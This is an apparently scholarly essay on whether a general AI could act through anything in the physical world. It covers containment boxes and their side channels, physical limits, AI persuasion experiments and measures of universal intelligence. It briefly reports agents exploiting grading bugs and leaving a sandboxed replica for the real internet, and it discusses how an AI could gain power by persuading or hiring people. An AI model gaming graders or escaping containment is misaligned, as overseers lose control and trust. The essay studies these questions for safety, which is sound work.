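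Yudkowsky admits that "almost all" is imprecise and gives a number instead. He says people should assign a probability of at least one in three to a superintelligence being "cognitively uncontainable" if its options are more complicated than those of a machine that only certifies mathematical proofs. A superintelligence, as he uses the word, outperforms every human on every cognitive problem. He doesn't explain how he derived the figure. It also applies only to superintelligences, and he doesn't think every general AI would be one.

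Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who cannot imagine everything it might play, but the novice can easily contain it in the wider world, because it will not reach out and knock over the board.

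The usual reason for uncontainability is that the agent is cleverer than its observer. A player weaker than Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, cannot predict its every move, because anyone who could would be able to play at least as well by making the predicted moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* says this unpredictability may disappear in a domain so simple and closed that people already know the best play. An agent no cleverer than people can also surprise them if it searches among strategies they are bad at thinking about.

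Even a fairly stupid agent can be uncontainable, so uncontainability depends on what observers can foresee and does not measure the agent's power. The fact that nobody can rule out a disaster may be reason enough for someone not to switch on a superintelligence. But "we cannot rule out that the AI will bring about this outcome" is a weaker statement than "the AI can bring about this outcome", and the claim that a general AI's options are the whole physical universe depends on the stronger one.

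A more extreme version is Yudkowsky's *strong uncontainability*, in which an agent can use causes that its observers are unable to model, so they might see its whole plan and fail to recognize that it would work. He imagines asking somebody from the tenth century how people in the twentieth might cool their houses. They could suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but not air conditioning. Even an exact blueprint would not persuade them, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can drive a compressor.

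Yudkowsky supports this possibility partly by induction. People in the tenth century could not have set bounds on what would be possible in the twentieth, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the true laws of nature. This is a good reason to think that some options are unknown to us, but a weaker reason to think that an AI would find them, because humanity needed ten centuries of experiments, mines and workshops to get from the diverted stream to the air conditioner. On the other side, he notes that chemists know the rules of their subject well enough to say that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. He also notes that the lack of any sign of visitors from other stars is weak evidence that nobody can travel faster than light, even if physics still has surprises left.

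### Connection without control

An agent may be connected to something without being able to control it. This is a problem for the argument, even if it is hard to deny that real outcomes have causes in many domains. Gravity alone connects every object to every other. Yudkowsky concedes the problem in his notes on rich domains. Throwing a pebble on Earth has some gravitational effect on the Moon, but he does not regard the effect as usefully controllable, because an AI could not isolate any part of it to steer. Lifting a one-kilogram stone by ten metres, for example, changes the Moon's acceleration by less than 10^−34 metres per second squared.

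The step from "everything affects everything" to "the agent can use anything" is valid only if the agent's effects are both large enough to matter and predictable enough for it to choose the outcome. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a tiny push may eventually produce a storm, but an agent that cannot predict which push leads to which storm gains no control over storms.

Yudkowsky replies that people are bad at judging which effects qualify. He cites an old experiment with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the ones that work best. It was searching for a circuit that would keep time, and it arrived at one that used its transistors as a radio. The experimenters had not thought of a radio, so the search did use a cause outside their plan. But the algorithm could try one design after another on physical hardware and keep whatever scored well. An AI in a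 sealed computer would have to work out the same trick without seeing whether its attempts had any effect outside.

Formal work on agents also gives Yudkowsky some support. In the standard model, an agent and its environment exchange only actions and observations. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) removed this separation in two stages, first letting the agent and the environment share computational storage, then having the environment carry out all the agent's computations. In such a model, the agent's official outputs are only some of its effects. A real computer draws power, gives off heat and emits radio noise while it computes its output.

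But making the agent part of its environment also limits what it can plan. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the difficulties, points out that such an agent's models must fit inside the environment they describe. The agent therefore lacks the complete model that a Go program can have of the board. So although an embedded agent has more ways to affect the world than its designers listed, it will overlook many of them.

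Bennett (2023) argues that the behaviour of software depends on the hardware that interprets it, and that this undermines claims about how a superintelligence made of software would behave. He calls the mistake "computational dualism", by analogy with the division between mind and body. This is a fair objection to claims about what "a general AI" can do that don't specify its hardware, connections or users. It has much less force against a claim about a particular system whose hardware and connections are known.

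### Narrow output channels

Even if any output enters the web of causes, it does not follow that the output can change much. In *relevant limited ai*, Yudkowsky describes a machine designed to have almost no influence. People give it a theorem, and it may output only a formal proof. A simple verifier, whose exact code is hidden from the machine, checks the proof inside a sealed-off part of the computer. The verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, then discards the proof. The hardware sits in a shielded box, and no person reads anything the machine writes.

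If the verifier works as intended, the machine can turn a 1 into a 0 by withholding a proof, but it cannot get a 1 for a theorem that cannot be proved. Given a thousand theorems, even a hostile machine can choose only which of the provable ones to leave uncertified. The check limits the machine more than the shortness of the answer does. If people asked the machine which of two policies a government should adopt, the answer would also be a single bit, but it would steer the decision and nobody could verify it. The designers would also have to control the timing, since a machine that can choose when to answer can encode information in the delay.

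Yudkowsky accepts that people might be able to contain this machine, in the sense that it would have no class of options they don't know about. He objects that it would be of little use, because nobody has proposed a plan that would protect the world from other, less restricted AIs by finding out which theorems are provable. He may be right, but the machine is still a clear exception to the claim that a general AI can act through anything, because the system behind the proofs could be as general as one likes and still have almost no ability to affect the world.

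Yudkowsky leaves open whether a less severe restriction would also work. It would have to keep human psychology out of the AI's reach and leave an option set "too small and flat" to contain anything interesting. "Flat" comes from picturing strategies as places on a map, where height is how well each one works. An agent that searches longer finds higher ground on a slope, but extra intelligence may gain it nothing on a plain with one inaccessible peak. He asks whether the highest reasonable confidence in such a box, under the best conditions, would be more like 20% or 80%, and does not answer.

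Ordinary text assistants are at the opposite extreme, because people read their words and act on them. A robot that can act only through explicit commands needs a large set of them. *WorldAPIs*, a thought experiment, had the language model GPT-4 turn wikiHow tutorials into programs for an agent in the physical world and invent a new command whenever the existing ones were not enough. Covering just half a percent of the tutorials took more than 300 commands. The researchers defined these commands but built nothing that could carry them out. A text assistant needs none of them in its action space, because its readers already know how to drill a hole or boil an egg, but it does depend on their willingness to do so.

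### Whether competence transfers

The premise that a general intelligence can learn the linking domains is the most disputed of the four. Yudkowsky supports it by comparing people with other animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a person can look at both and imagine an enormous dam with a honeycomb structure inside. People also build skyscrapers and space probes, though evolution gave them no instincts for doing so. He infers that many tasks that look different require some of the same underlying mental work, and that people are better at that work than chimpanzees are.

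Somebody might propose to make an AI safe by teaching it to do good things but not bad things. Yudkowsky compares this to asking for an AI that can drive blue cars but not red ones. Driving a blue car and driving a red one involve almost exactly the same problems, so an AI that can do one is a tiny step from doing the other, and its designers would need to add something special to prevent it.

He puts reversing a cryptographic hash at the other extreme. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string and is meant to be practically impossible to run backwards. Suppose someone picks a long random text, computes a 4,096-bit hash from it, and writes a tiny program that stores the text. The program can "reverse" this one hash instantly. If the hash function is secure, a superintelligence cannot, unless it inspects the program or finds a way to make it output the text. Guessing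 would take about 2^4096 attempts, and there are only about 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. In the milder case of Go, some people had expected superhuman play to require general AI, but a specialized program was enough.

Most of the serious disagreement is about tasks between these extremes. An AI might be a superhuman engineer but know little about human psychology. An AI that only writes plans for people to carry out might have a very different design from one that acts by itself. Yudkowsky acknowledges that people have seriously held both views, and he treats how far apart these abilities are as a factual question. The answer is important to the argument about options because nearly every way of getting from a text output to a bridge or a factory depends on somebody's decision. An AI that understood engineering but not psychology could design the bridge but might not be able to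 persuade anyone to build it.

Some critics deny that even people have this general ability. According to The New Atlantis, the technology writer Kevin Kelly holds that humans do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs won't either. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* argues that the psychologists' *g* factor describes a correlation between human abilities and does not imply that people are intelligent across all domains. People would probably do very badly on the scale underlying AIXI, the mathematical model of an ideal agent.

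Yudkowsky can accept nearly all of this. He also says that *g* is the wrong thing to look at, because it concerns differences between people, and he wants to explain the difference between people and chimpanzees. He writes that someone trying to build the first aeroplane should ask how birds stay up rather than why some pigeons fly faster than others. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an article on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, claims only that generality comes in degrees and that people have much more of it than a chess program. He does not claim that people can learn everything. The article proposes judging generality by how much a system can learn rather than how much it knows. For example, a newcomer who memorizes three routes through a town can manage those routes, while one who studies the map can also find a way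 round a traffic jam.

According to the same article, nobody has a mature formal theory of generality or knows how it works. This is a serious gap, because without a theory nobody can calculate how far competence in one domain will carry an agent in another. The case rests on one species and a few suggestive programs, including AlphaGo. Deep Blue's methods did not work for Go, but a variant of AlphaGo's methods broke records in chess and could also play Atari video games.

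Learning a domain also requires information about it. In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. He reasons that each new bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and that people come nowhere near this limit. No experiment supports the claim about the apple, though he is surely right that people waste a lot of information. But a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, as he also notes, so no amount of intelligence could extract Lee Sedol's telephone number from the video.

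Lack of information limits today's language models less than it limited AlphaGo. On Arbital, Yudkowsky compared the AI programs of the time to the bee and the beaver, because they could play chess or Go but could not learn about phones or internet security. Current models learn about all these subjects from text before anyone gives them a task, so they start with much of the knowledge that his imagined Go player had to acquire. However, knowing about phones, sleep and Go separately is easier than combining that knowledge into a plan that works.

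### What an agent can do and what it considers

An agent might have all the knowledge for such a plan and never think of making one. Yudkowsky describes systems that appear to plan ahead but only repeat what worked before. A program that has learned the video game Pong may have no model of what happens when it moves the paddle, and may just make the moves that previously led to winning. Spiders build webs that catch prey because natural selection favoured ancestors that did so. These systems depend on the environment staying much the same, and they don't look for new ways to reach the goal.

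The difference matters even for very capable agents. Two programming agents might have the same knowledge of computers and people. One looks for the actions most likely to result in finished software, so it may notice that taking over more computers would help. The other has learned to write and test code and doesn't approach its work as a search for such actions, though it could describe the same scheme if asked. A test in which people ask an agent to carry out a plan measures what the agent can do, so it will not distinguish between these two.

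Yudkowsky expects planning of the first kind to be hard to avoid. Working out how to reach a result is most of what makes an advanced AI useful, and strong optimization may produce planners even when nobody intends it. Natural selection cannot plan, but its strong optimization for reproduction eventually produced people, who can. But people use birth control, so they do not pursue the result that natural selection optimized for. Training may well create an agent that plans across domains without determining which goals it pursues or how widely it searches.

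Some agents have already acted outside their assigned tasks. In Song and colleagues' tests, Qwen often went from the replica of Reddit to the real internet, though this did not help with its task. Other agents have raised their scores by exploiting mistakes in a test environment or in the program that graded them, instead of doing the work.

The grading program can affect the result of such a test without being one of the permitted moves, roughly as an opponent's sleep can affect a game of Go. An agent that exploits the program is using an option that nobody meant it to have. This evidence is narrower than Yudkowsky's conclusion, though. An agent can find a grader's mistake by trial and error, as the evolutionary algorithm found its radio, and can exploit it without anyone's agreement. A plan that involved a hospital, a court or a factory would also need the cooperation of people who could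 refuse.

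## What limits an AI's effects on the world

Some obstacles to an AI's goals come from the laws of physics and would stop any agent, however intelligent. Others depend on the time, equipment and cooperation an agent has, and writers on AI disagree about how many of these obstacles greater intelligence would remove.

### Distance, energy and chaos

Nothing travels faster than light, so in the next hundred years an AI cannot affect anything more than a hundred light years away. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. Over longer periods an AI's effects could reach farther, but only up to a point, because the expansion of space is accelerating. If a galaxy is far enough away, light that leaves Earth today will never reach it, because the space in between grows too fast.

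*The Edges of Our Universe* (Toby Ord, 2021) calculates how far an effect from Earth could ever reach. The *observable universe*, which contains everything that could have sent us a signal since the Big Bang, has a radius of 46.4 billion light years. The *affectable universe*, Ord's name for everything that a signal from Earth could still reach, has a radius of 16.5 billion light years. Both figures use present-day distances. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the affectable universe has (16.5 / 46.4)³, or about 4.5%, of the observable universe's volume. It contains roughly 20 billion galaxies, and about three become unreachable each year.

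To do much in another galaxy, an AI would have to send machines, which are slower than light. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach only a tenth as far as light could, and so a thousandth of the volume. If an agent stays on Earth and wants to see the results of its actions, a signal must also come back, which halves the maximum distance and leaves an eighth of the affectable volume. The agent could send machines that make their own decisions, but it would then depend on them to keep the same goals for billions of years. Ord raises a similar worry about civilizations whose values drift as they spread.

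Most effects that reach a distant place make no difference there. *The Evolution of Our Local Cosmic Domain* (2010) distinguishes the region that could have influenced us, given the speed of light, from the region whose matter and events have significantly shaped our part of the universe. The same distinction applies to influences travelling outwards. According to Ord, today's television broadcasts will approach the edge of the affectable universe, but they may be too thinly spread, and their wavelengths too stretched, for anyone there to detect.

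These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which a constant "dark energy" keeps the universe's expansion accelerating. Ord warns that this is not settled. If the expansion stops accelerating, the limits could be very different, though the speed of light would still restrict what an agent can affect by any given date.

An agent also needs energy to think. By Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit of information must spend at least *kT* ln 2 joules, where *T* is its temperature in kelvins and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^−23. Ord puts the total energy of the affectable universe at about 10^70 joules, and the lowest temperature to which the universe will cool at about 10^−30 kelvin. At that temperature each erasure costs about 10^−53 joules, so all the energy in the affectable universe would pay for about 10^123 erasures. A text assistant choosing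 among 10^5000 possible messages could therefore never test them one by one if each test erased even a single bit. (A computer that erased nothing could escape this particular limit in principle, but would still need time for each test.)

Chaos limits how far ahead any agent can forecast. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once the error is about a thousand times its original size. The forecast then lasts ten days, because 2^10 = 1,024. Measurements a thousand times more precise would add only ten days, and a forecast for day 40 would need measurements about a billion times more precise. A cleverer agent may have better instruments and equations, but each improvement extends the forecast very little.

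This limits what an agent can achieve by acting once and then waiting a long time. It matters less for an agent that can observe the results and correct them. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees through the winter without forecasting the weather, because it reacts whenever the temperature changes.

A general AI therefore can't act on the whole physical universe, if "whole" has its ordinary meaning. But it could still do a great deal on Earth within these limits. Light could circle the planet about seven times in a second, and building a bridge or a factory doesn't require a galaxy's worth of energy or a perfect weather forecast.

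### Whatever physics allows

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that, with the right knowledge, people could achieve any physical transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid. If no law forbade a transformation but no technology could ever achieve it, whatever people knew, that would be a regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that regularities have explanations, and that the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so the transformation would be forbidden after all.

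If Deutsch is right, an intelligent agent could, in the very long run, bring about any outcome that physics allows. But most of the practical difficulty lies in getting the right knowledge. His claim that this knowledge is possible leaves open whether a particular agent can get it, how long that would take and what equipment it would need. In Deutsch's sense, air conditioning was achievable in the tenth century, although nobody alive then could have built it.

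An AI also needs a way to use its knowledge. Yudkowsky's sealed proof machine might know exactly how to build an air conditioner, but it could not build one by producing proofs. Deutsch's claim is about what technology could do given suitable materials and time, so it doesn't establish what one agent could do through one set of outputs.

Deutsch thinks that people can already, in principle, understand anything that can be understood, so a machine might think faster or remember more than a person but could not grasp a kind of explanation that people can't. He also thinks that creating knowledge requires matter, energy and evidence as well as thought. How much a fast thinker can do before it runs short of evidence and materials varies from task to task.

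### When intelligence is not what is missing

An air force needs both planes and pilots, so one that is short of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, applies this economic reasoning to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a task would benefit from a little more intelligence.

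In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei imagines a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can use the internet, order materials, direct experiments and control laboratory equipment. He guesses that five factors would limit it. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and scientists often have to finish one experiment before they can design the next. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. The other three are the unpredictability of some systems, the constraints that people impose, and physical laws.

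To illustrate the first factor, suppose that a new drug takes ten years to develop. Researchers spend six of those years thinking, planning and analysing, and four waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. An AI that did the thinking a hundred times as fast would cut the total to just over four years, and one that did it a million times as fast would still need four. To cut the total further, it would have to shorten the waiting.

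Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits. It might discover how to learn from cells in a dish what scientists now learn from live animals, or help build a bigger particle accelerator. He predicts that the limits will hold AI back heavily at first and less over time, except where the laws of physics are absolute. He rejects both the idea that a powerful AI would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little.

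Amodei's evidence comes mainly from biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. Many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The same few researchers also tend to make several of the discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Amodei concludes that more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as fast. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on successes that are easy to recognize in hindsight. A fair test would also count the ideas that looked just as promising and failed after years of experiments.

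The constraints that people impose differ in kind from the other four factors. Amodei writes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people. The legal requirements on a clinical trial limit such an AI because it chooses to respect them. They would restrict an AI without those values only if someone could detect what it was doing and stop it, so the same law might delay its project by only days rather than years.

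*The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei's later essay on the dangers of powerful AI, repeats his 2024 definition of the term word for word. Under that definition, the system has internet access and can make purchases and use laboratory equipment from the start. His estimates of what powerful AI could do therefore apply to a system that somebody has already connected to the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, think this connection deserves most of the attention. They distinguish a system's *capability* from its *power*, meaning its ability to change its environment, and consider "superintelligence" incoherent until someone specifies which of the two it refers to. People today have much the same brains as people thousands of years ago but can change their surroundings far more, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to knowledge and tools. So a developer can make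 a system more capable without making it more powerful, and people can control its power by auditing it, monitoring it, installing automatic cut-offs and giving it only the access its task requires.

Kapoor made the same argument in a podcast episode described by the Carnegie Endowment. He said that even capable systems depend on human and institutional choices to have power in the real world. One of his examples was radiology, where human specialists are still in demand despite AI.

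The distinction is useful, but the historical argument is less convincing as reassurance. Human intelligence produced human tools, and a new AI would start with the internet and the written record of how people made everything else, rather than with stone axes.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people who list such obstacles tend to imagine the AI tackling each one as a human organization would. An AI with an internet connection could earn money and pay people to do physical work for it, or find people willing to help for free. It could also learn more from each experiment than human scientists do, and so need fewer experiments.

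This reply is strongest where the obstacle is slow or inefficient human work, and weaker where nobody has collected the necessary data. It also assumes that people are easy to recruit and direct, which researchers can test. A text assistant needs readers who are able and willing to do what it describes, and two experiments from 2026 each examine one of these conditions.

### Readers who are willing but unskilled

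In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave people a laboratory and an incentive to succeed, then tested whether language models helped them. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use both language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

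The five tasks modelled the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants how to do them. The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was whether a participant completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 participants succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the group without them (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance.

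The models may still have helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. More people in that group also completed the step in question for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks after the trial, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have modestly reduced the chance of success, had no effect or more than doubled it.

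The main result is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial is more informative about why the text did not help more. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices did not always notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a sample clean. The errors may become less common as models improve, but manual skill is hard to teach through text, even when the advice is good.

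The models in the trial are now more than a year old, so it can't show how much current ones would help. It also tested novices, whereas an AI that could hire trained technicians would have little need to teach beginners. In other respects the trial was easier than doing the work outside it, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, split the procedure into separate tasks and simplified some of them. The trial therefore covered only part of a longer process, and a knowledgeable text assistant and a willing reader were seldom enough to complete that part.

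### Readers who have to agree

The participants in the laboratory trial had already agreed to do the work, but an AI with plans of its own might have to persuade people first. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations, in four experiments run from October 2025 to May 2026.

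In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included top performers from a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, researched them for about eight hours, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The shifts in agreement below are measured against a conversation about something unrelated to politics.

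| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes and how fast. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short replies at human speed, it did about as well as debaters who had spent eight hours practising against it and studying its methods. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect on opinion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

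Institutions could therefore reduce an AI's influence simply by limiting how much it writes to each person, without having to understand its arguments or detect its mistakes. But the AI would still be as persuasive as a coached elite debater, and unlike the debater, it could hold a million conversations at once.

The experiments also suggest that it matters how many people have to agree. Among people who started out opposed to a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with at most 34% for any human group. Suppose these were the chances of persuading each of five sceptical officials, independently of one another. If all five had to approve a plan, the AI would succeed about 2.5% of the time (0.48^5) and the human about 0.5%. If any one official could approve it, the AI would succeed about 96% of the time and the human about 87%. Requiring a whole committee to agree is therefore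 a serious obstacle even to a very good persuader, while an agent that needs only one helper, and can keep asking until somebody says yes, faces hardly any obstacle. Yudkowsky and Soares's reply about hired hands applies much better to an agent that needs one helper than to one that needs a whole committee's approval.

The fourth experiment measured action by giving people a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the same charity for seven years, raised it by about 7 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though the sums were small.

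Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment is slight evidence against that prediction, because the donors gave up money. But giving pennies to a respected charity is very different from handing over a password or ignoring a safety rule, and nobody in the experiment had much reason to resist.

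Most of the effect also wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. This fading is a bigger problem for a plan that needs an engineer's support until a bridge is finished than for one that needs a single quick decision, unless the AI can keep talking to the engineer.

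Hackenburg and colleagues point out that however persuasive an AI is, it still has to reach its audience. Messaging services check who is using them, and people outside a paid study rarely give a stranger 14 minutes of attention. The human persuaders were also strangers, so the results may not apply when an AI competes with a friend or a trusted doctor.

### Other AI systems

Each person in these experiments heard from one persuader at a time. In a real dispute, an AI might face another AI that was just as persuasive and wanted the opposite result. Two agents that want incompatible outcomes can't both succeed, however intelligent they are. If one can attain its outcome with a probability of 0.9 whatever the other does, the other's chance is at most 0.1. What an AI can achieve therefore depends on which other systems exist, as well as on its own abilities.

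Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that when both sides of a campaign have equally good systems, power may pass to the companies that build them, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. Rival systems also restrain each other only if they have different goals. The powerful AI that Amodei describes runs as millions of copies that can work together on one task, and copies of the same system might have little reason to obstruct each other.

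## Generality as success in many environments

An agent's success depends on what it is connected to, who reads its output and who competes with it, so the same system can be powerful in one setting and helpless in another. A definition of intelligence can account for this by averaging an agent's success over many settings. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a formula that does this, based on their idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

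### The formula

In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action from a fixed, finite list. The rewards define the agent's goal.

In one of their examples, somebody tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head will be right half the time. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, the same agent will be right only 18% of the time, while one that always guesses two will be right 81%. An agent that counts the results and adjusts its guesses can do well with either pair of coins.

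Legg and Hutter call an agent's overall score its *universal intelligence*, Υ:

Υ(*π*) = the sum, over every environment *μ* in *E*, of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

- *π* is the agent, or more exactly its policy, which gives the probability of each action after each possible history.
- *μ* is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after each possible history.
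- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1 count, so *V* is between 0 and 1.
- *E* is the set of all such environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

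The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. An agent that assumes simple patterns will be right more often when environments with simple patterns have more weight.

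A simple environment is not necessarily easy, and one with intricate rules is very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because it can do only one thing. Legg and Hutter describe a crude learner that would score higher. It keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and acts at random 10% of the time. It would play terrible chess, but it would pick up some of the simple patterns in a vast number of other environments. AIXI, the ideal agent that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. Nobody can calculate an exact score for a real system, because no program can compute *K* in general, but researchers could estimate the score from a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would score, since much of the human brain is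 specialized for the human senses.

In this formula, the agent's set of possible outputs stays the same while the environments vary. An agent that can output only "left" and "right" might be steering a cart in one environment and choosing between two drugs in another, and it has to learn which from the results. A high score therefore shows that the agent does well across many possible environments, but doesn't measure how much it can affect in the actual world. If an engineer disconnects the agent from a video game and connects it to a dam, its causal reach increases enormously, but its universal intelligence stays the same because both environments were already in the sum.

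The actual world hardly affects the score. Suppose the shortest program for our world, including the agent's place in it and the source of its rewards, were only 1,000 bits long. Its weight would be 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, so an agent could fail completely here and lose no noticeable part of its score. An agent that did well in most simple and moderately complex environments would still be very good at discovering what its outputs do, and this would probably help it in our world. Yudkowsky's premise that a general intelligence can learn the domains that link its outputs to an outcome describes a similar skill. The formula contains nothing that corresponds to his premises about what those outputs can affect.

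### Choosing the weights

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits and therefore weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist gets the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others. A generalist gets 0.6 in all three, and a slightly weaker generalist gets 0.55. The table gives their scores, first with these complexities and then with the order of complexities reversed.

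| Agent | Rewards | Complexities 1, 2, 3 | Complexities 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Weaker generalist | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.481 | 0.481 |

The specialist beats the weaker generalist under the original complexities but loses badly when they are reversed, even though the agents are the same. Complexities can change like this because the length of a program depends on the *reference machine*, the idealized computer that runs it. For example, the program for a chess environment would be very short on a machine with a built-in command for chess.

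Switching machines can lengthen any program by only a limited number of bits, because one machine can always run a program that imitates the other. No complexity in the table changes by more than two bits, but a two-bit change alters a weight by a factor of four. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple, but they had no elegant way to select the right machine.

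Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved that a badly chosen machine can make the measure almost worthless. For any environment, such as chess, he constructed a machine on which the single digit "1" is a complete program for that environment, while the program for any other environment must start with a long string of zeros. With ten zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of less than 0.001. A perfect chess program then scores at least 0.5, and an agent that is brilliant at everything except chess scores less than 0.001. The machine is obviously contrived, and a limit on the machine's own complexity might exclude it. Still, the formula measures generality only after somebody has chosen a sensible machine, and it doesn't specify how to choose one.

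Hibbard also thought it odd to give short programs the most weight, since the programs define the environments an agent is tested in, and longer programs tend to produce harder environments. But if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

He proposed using finite-state machines instead, which are environments with a limited number of internal states and a fixed rule for moving between them. He counted only machines with *L* to *H* states. The lower limit stops a few trivial environments from dominating the score. The upper limit makes the number of environments finite, so complex ones can have at least as much weight as simple ones. He noted that the upper limit also fits an estimate that the universe contains no more than 10^90 bits of information. He gave equal weight to all machines with the same number of states.

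### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hibbard proved that if all environments in his finite model have equal weight and none ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score. That score is the average of the possible rewards, so more intelligent agents score no higher than others.

A small example shows why. An agent presses one of two buttons, A or B, and each button gives either 0 or 1 point. There are four possible worlds, and A gives a point in two of them, as does B. Adding a second round, in which the points may be different, makes sixteen possible worlds. Suppose the agent presses A in the first round and gets a point. Eight worlds remain possible, and A gives a point in the second round in exactly four of them, so the agent has learned nothing about the second round. Across the sixteen worlds, a brilliant agent, a random one and one that always presses A would all average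 half a point per round.

Hibbard's proof is a version of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to this theorem, all optimization methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. If one method does better than another on some problems, it must do worse on others by the same total amount.

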